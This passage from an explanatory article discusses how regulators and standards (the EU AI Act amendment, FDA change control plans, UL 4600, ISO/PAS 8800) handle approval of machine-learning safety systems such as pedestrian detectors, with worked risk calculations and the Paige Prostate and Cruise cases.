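The Act applies to cars only indirectly, through vehicle legislation. Before the July amendment, it would have applied more directly if the maker had sold the same detector for forklift trucks, which are machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and include monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

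The European Union's amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. A detector that brakes for pedestrians qualifies, but a system that a forklift maker describes as an aid to efficient driving might not, even if workers come to rely on it to stop. Regulators would do well to check how customers use such a product, as well as how the documentation describes it.

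### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a major change, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

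The FDA's guidance from December 2024 recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, with acceptance criteria.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

The guidance isn't binding and doesn't ask for an assurance case. It lets the maker leave tests of future versions until later, but the version the maker wants to sell now must still meet the normal standard. If a retrained model fails the agreed tests, the maker can't release it under the plan.

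### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes its approach as a claim-based safety case that covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on assurance arguments. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must eventually withdraw or convert into a more permanent one.

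The organisations that publish these two standards can't allow a car onto the road or take it off again. An authority could accept conformity with UL 4600 as evidence, and a law could make conformity compulsory, but the carmaker can't treat a favourable assessment against the standard as permission to drive. UL 4600 also sets no maximum accident rate, so an assessor could find that a safety case conforms while a regulator considers the risk too high.

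### Six ways to approve a system with something unproven

Whatever the legal regime, the practical options are similar. Each of them changes the argument.

| Option | Change to the argument | What happens to the original open claim |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating domain | Needs a new claim that the system stays inside the domain | Removed from scope |
| Human supervision | Needs a new claim that a person will catch the model's errors | Removed from scope and replaced by a claim about the person and the model together |
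| Independent monitor | Needs a new claim that another device will catch the errors | Removed from scope, if the monitor is good enough by itself |
| Limit on criticality | Has to show that an ML failure can't cause the worst accidents | Weakened, so existing evidence may be enough to close it |
| Monitoring after release | Replaces a claim about future performance with claims about noticing and responding | Postponed |
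| Pre-agreed changes | Needs a new claim that the tests for each later version are adequate | Postponed for later versions only |

None of the six closes the maker's original claim, because only evidence can do that. Most of them replace it with another claim, which is worthwhile if the new claim is easier to support.

#### Human supervision

Supervision works best when the person has time to check the system's output. A pathologist can look at a biopsy again before signing a report. At 50 km/h, a supervising driver who takes two seconds to notice a pedestrian the system missed and start braking has travelled 28 metres. If the pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead, supervision would make no difference. To replace G7 with a claim about supervision, the carmaker would need evidence from real drivers, including bored ones, and would have to stop claiming that the car is driverless.

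#### An independent monitor

Suppose the original detector misses 2% of pedestrians in fog, and the carmaker adds a thermal camera that misses 5%. If the two fail independently, both miss the same person 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of the time. But both may miss people half hidden behind parked cars. If the thermal camera misses half of the people that the detector misses, both miss 1% of pedestrians, ten times as many. The carmaker therefore has to support a claim about how often the two fail together, and separate tests of each device don't show this.

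Another problem is that the 2% figure could come only from the winter tests, which the maker hasn't run. Without them, a cautious regulator should assume that the detector misses everyone in fog. The thermal camera would then have to meet the safety requirements alone, and it almost certainly wouldn't, because it misses one person in 20.

#### Limits on criticality

Aviation engineers grade software by the worst consequences of its failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). In its concept paper, EASA anticipates restricting the use of ML at levels A and B until the industry has more experience with it. Claims about a model used at the lower levels are easier to support, because less harm would follow if they were false.

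The carmaker could impose a similar limit by using the detector only to warn a human driver. If the detector missed a pedestrian, the driver would be no worse off than in a car without it, provided the driver hadn't started to depend on the warnings. This is a reasonable way to gain experience in snow, but it would be of little help to a company that wants to run driverless taxis.

#### Pre-agreed changes

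For the detector, a change plan might allow the maker to retrain the model every year, as long as the new version misses no more people than the approved one on a fixed set of tests. However, the maker can keep testing new models until one passes. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the maker independently tests 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring new test images for each attempt and a record of failed attempts.

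In an October 2026 presentation, the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate how car manufacturers manage AI, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would save a great deal of work, but approval would depend more on the claim that the manufacturer's process catches bad updates. The evidence for that claim would come mainly from updates that had already gone wrong.

### A narrower domain for G7

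If the carmaker deletes G7 and limits the detector to dry and rainy weather, it needs to add claims that the cars recognise fog and snow (G8) and that they stop safely if the weather changes during a journey (G9). These claims concern the whole car, so they belong in the kind of system-level argument that the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* covers.

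G8 is harder to support than it looks, because another ML model trained to recognise fog from camera images would need foggy test images, which the maker doesn't have. A conventional visibility sensor with its own test record would be better, perhaps with a rule that keeps the fleet in the garage when the forecast is bad.

An example with invented numbers shows how good the recognition has to be. The maker plans to run 1,000 cars for 2,000 hours a year each, or 2 million hours in total. It argues for a rate of one serious accident in 10 million hours, or 0.2 a year. The city has fog or snow on 40 days a year, which would account for about 219,000 of the fleet's hours if the weather lasted all day. Suppose the true rate in such weather is one accident in 10,000 hours.

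| Share of foggy and snowy hours that the cars recognise | Hours driven in them anyway | Extra serious accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (no restriction) | 219,000 | 22 |
| 99% | 2,190 | 0.22 |
| 99.9% | 219 | 0.02 |

A system that recognises fog and snow 99% of the time prevents nearly all the extra accidents, but the remaining ones still double the accident rate that the maker argued for. At 99.9%, they raise it by only about a tenth. A regulator who accepts the narrower domain should therefore ask for a figure for G8, because the system will still encounter snow on the streets after snow is removed from the domain description.

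G9 also needs attention. The UN working group is still discussing what should happen after a car leaves its operating domain, including whether the automated feature should switch off. A car that stops in the middle of a foggy road avoids relying on its detector but may endanger the traffic behind it.

### Monitoring after release for G5

If the maker replaces G5 with the weaker claim about noticing and responding to a decline, the maker will need monitoring, which the draft UN rules would require anyway. According to Consumer Reports, the draft requires manufacturers to promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant events, and periodically report broader trends.

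The carmaker's fleet drives 1 million hours in its first six months, and a regulator must judge how much it can learn from the results. If serious accidents happen independently at a steady rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*).

| True rate of serious accidents | Expected number in six months | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million hours (the maker's claim) | 0.1 | 90% |
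| One in 1 million hours | 1 | 37% |
| One in 100,000 hours | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

Six months without a serious accident would rule out a disastrous decline. But the fleet would have more than a one-in-three chance of going that long without one even if the cars were ten times as dangerous as the maker claimed. To show the claimed rate with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a serious accident, which would take 15 years, and the maker would have replaced the model many times by then.

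Accident counts also can't be interpreted without the number of hours or miles driven, which Consumer Reports wants American regulators to collect. Ten accidents could be a good record for a large fleet but a bad one for a small fleet.

Makers also look for signs that a detector has got worse before an accident happens. UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds that test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. A paper the European Commission submitted to the UN working group in October 2026 tested several indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. At distinguishing crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

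Those results are encouraging for collisions between vehicles, but they don't transfer easily to G5. The distance to the vehicle ahead doesn't measure the risk to pedestrians. A car can calculate the time before it hits a pedestrian only if it has detected the pedestrian, and the most important failures are those in which it hasn't detected them. The maker would need a different indicator, such as how often the detector first registers people when they are already close to the car. A rise in late detections would be a reason to investigate before anyone got hurt.

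Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the Gaps* proposes using criteria for deployment and continuous assurance to keep risk acceptable while uncertainty remains, and aims to reduce that uncertainty over time. The carmaker could, for example, start with 50 cars and add more only if the number of late detections stays below an agreed limit. A smaller fleet produces evidence more slowly but limits the harm if G5 is false.

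### Paige Prostate and Cruise

Two American decisions show regulators dealing with the limits of ML systems, although neither concerned a formal assurance case.

In September 2021, the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, the cancer detection software later used in the British hospital study. According to the agency's announcement, 16 pathologists had examined 527 biopsy images, 171 of them with cancer, with and without the software. The software improved their detection of cancer on individual images by 7.3% on average. The study did not evaluate the effect on a patient's final diagnosis, which usually depends on several biopsies.

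The FDA authorised the software anyway, as an aid to pathologists. The agency named missed cancers and false alarms as risks, but considered them mitigated because a qualified pathologist would evaluate each case alongside the patient's history and could order more tests. In effect, the FDA accepted a claim about pathologists reading single images and left open a broader claim about diagnoses. This was probably reasonable, since the pathologist still saw the original image and could overrule the software. The same decision would have been much harder to justify for software that issued reports by itself.

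By contrast, on 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company that ran driverless taxis. On 2 October in San Francisco, a human-driven car had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV judged the vehicles unsafe for the public and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver on board.

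The DMV thus withdrew one permission but kept a more restricted one, which relied on human supervision instead of a claim that the car was safe alone. The accident also showed that the reasoning behind the taxi's behaviour lacked a condition. Pulling over after a collision is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but not if someone is under the car.

For G5, the most worrying part is that the DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. Monitoring after release gives a regulator little protection if the company being monitored controls what the regulator sees. A carmaker that relies on monitoring to support its case should expect the authority to ask for direct access to recordings, at least after a serious accident.

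### Approval and a company's own declaration

Aurora announced that the safety case for its driverless trucks was closed. The company made that judgment itself, and no federal regulator had to agree. Consumer Reports explains that the United States relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts through enforcement and defect investigations once the vehicles are on the road.

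This may change, but not quickly. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary framework for evaluating automated vehicles. In July 2026, the agency began collecting comments on new guidance, which will also be voluntary and may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until July 2027. The UN template includes the submission of a valid safety case, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but a country that finds it can't adopt the template only has to give notice and explain why.

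Consumer Reports worries that safety cases without independent assessment would become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants NHTSA to evaluate them itself or require independent experts to do so. A company does have a strong reason to assess its own case honestly, since a serious accident could ruin it, and Aurora postponed its launch when its case was unfinished. But a company that is running out of money may see delay as the greater danger, and outsiders can't tell from the word "closed" whether the company was more concerned about an accident or a delay.

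Under self-certification, the carmaker can decide that its monitoring plan for the pedestrian detector is enough for G5, and that decision stands until something goes wrong. Under Regulation 185, the approval authority could conclude that the same plan would detect a decline too late and refuse to approve the car.
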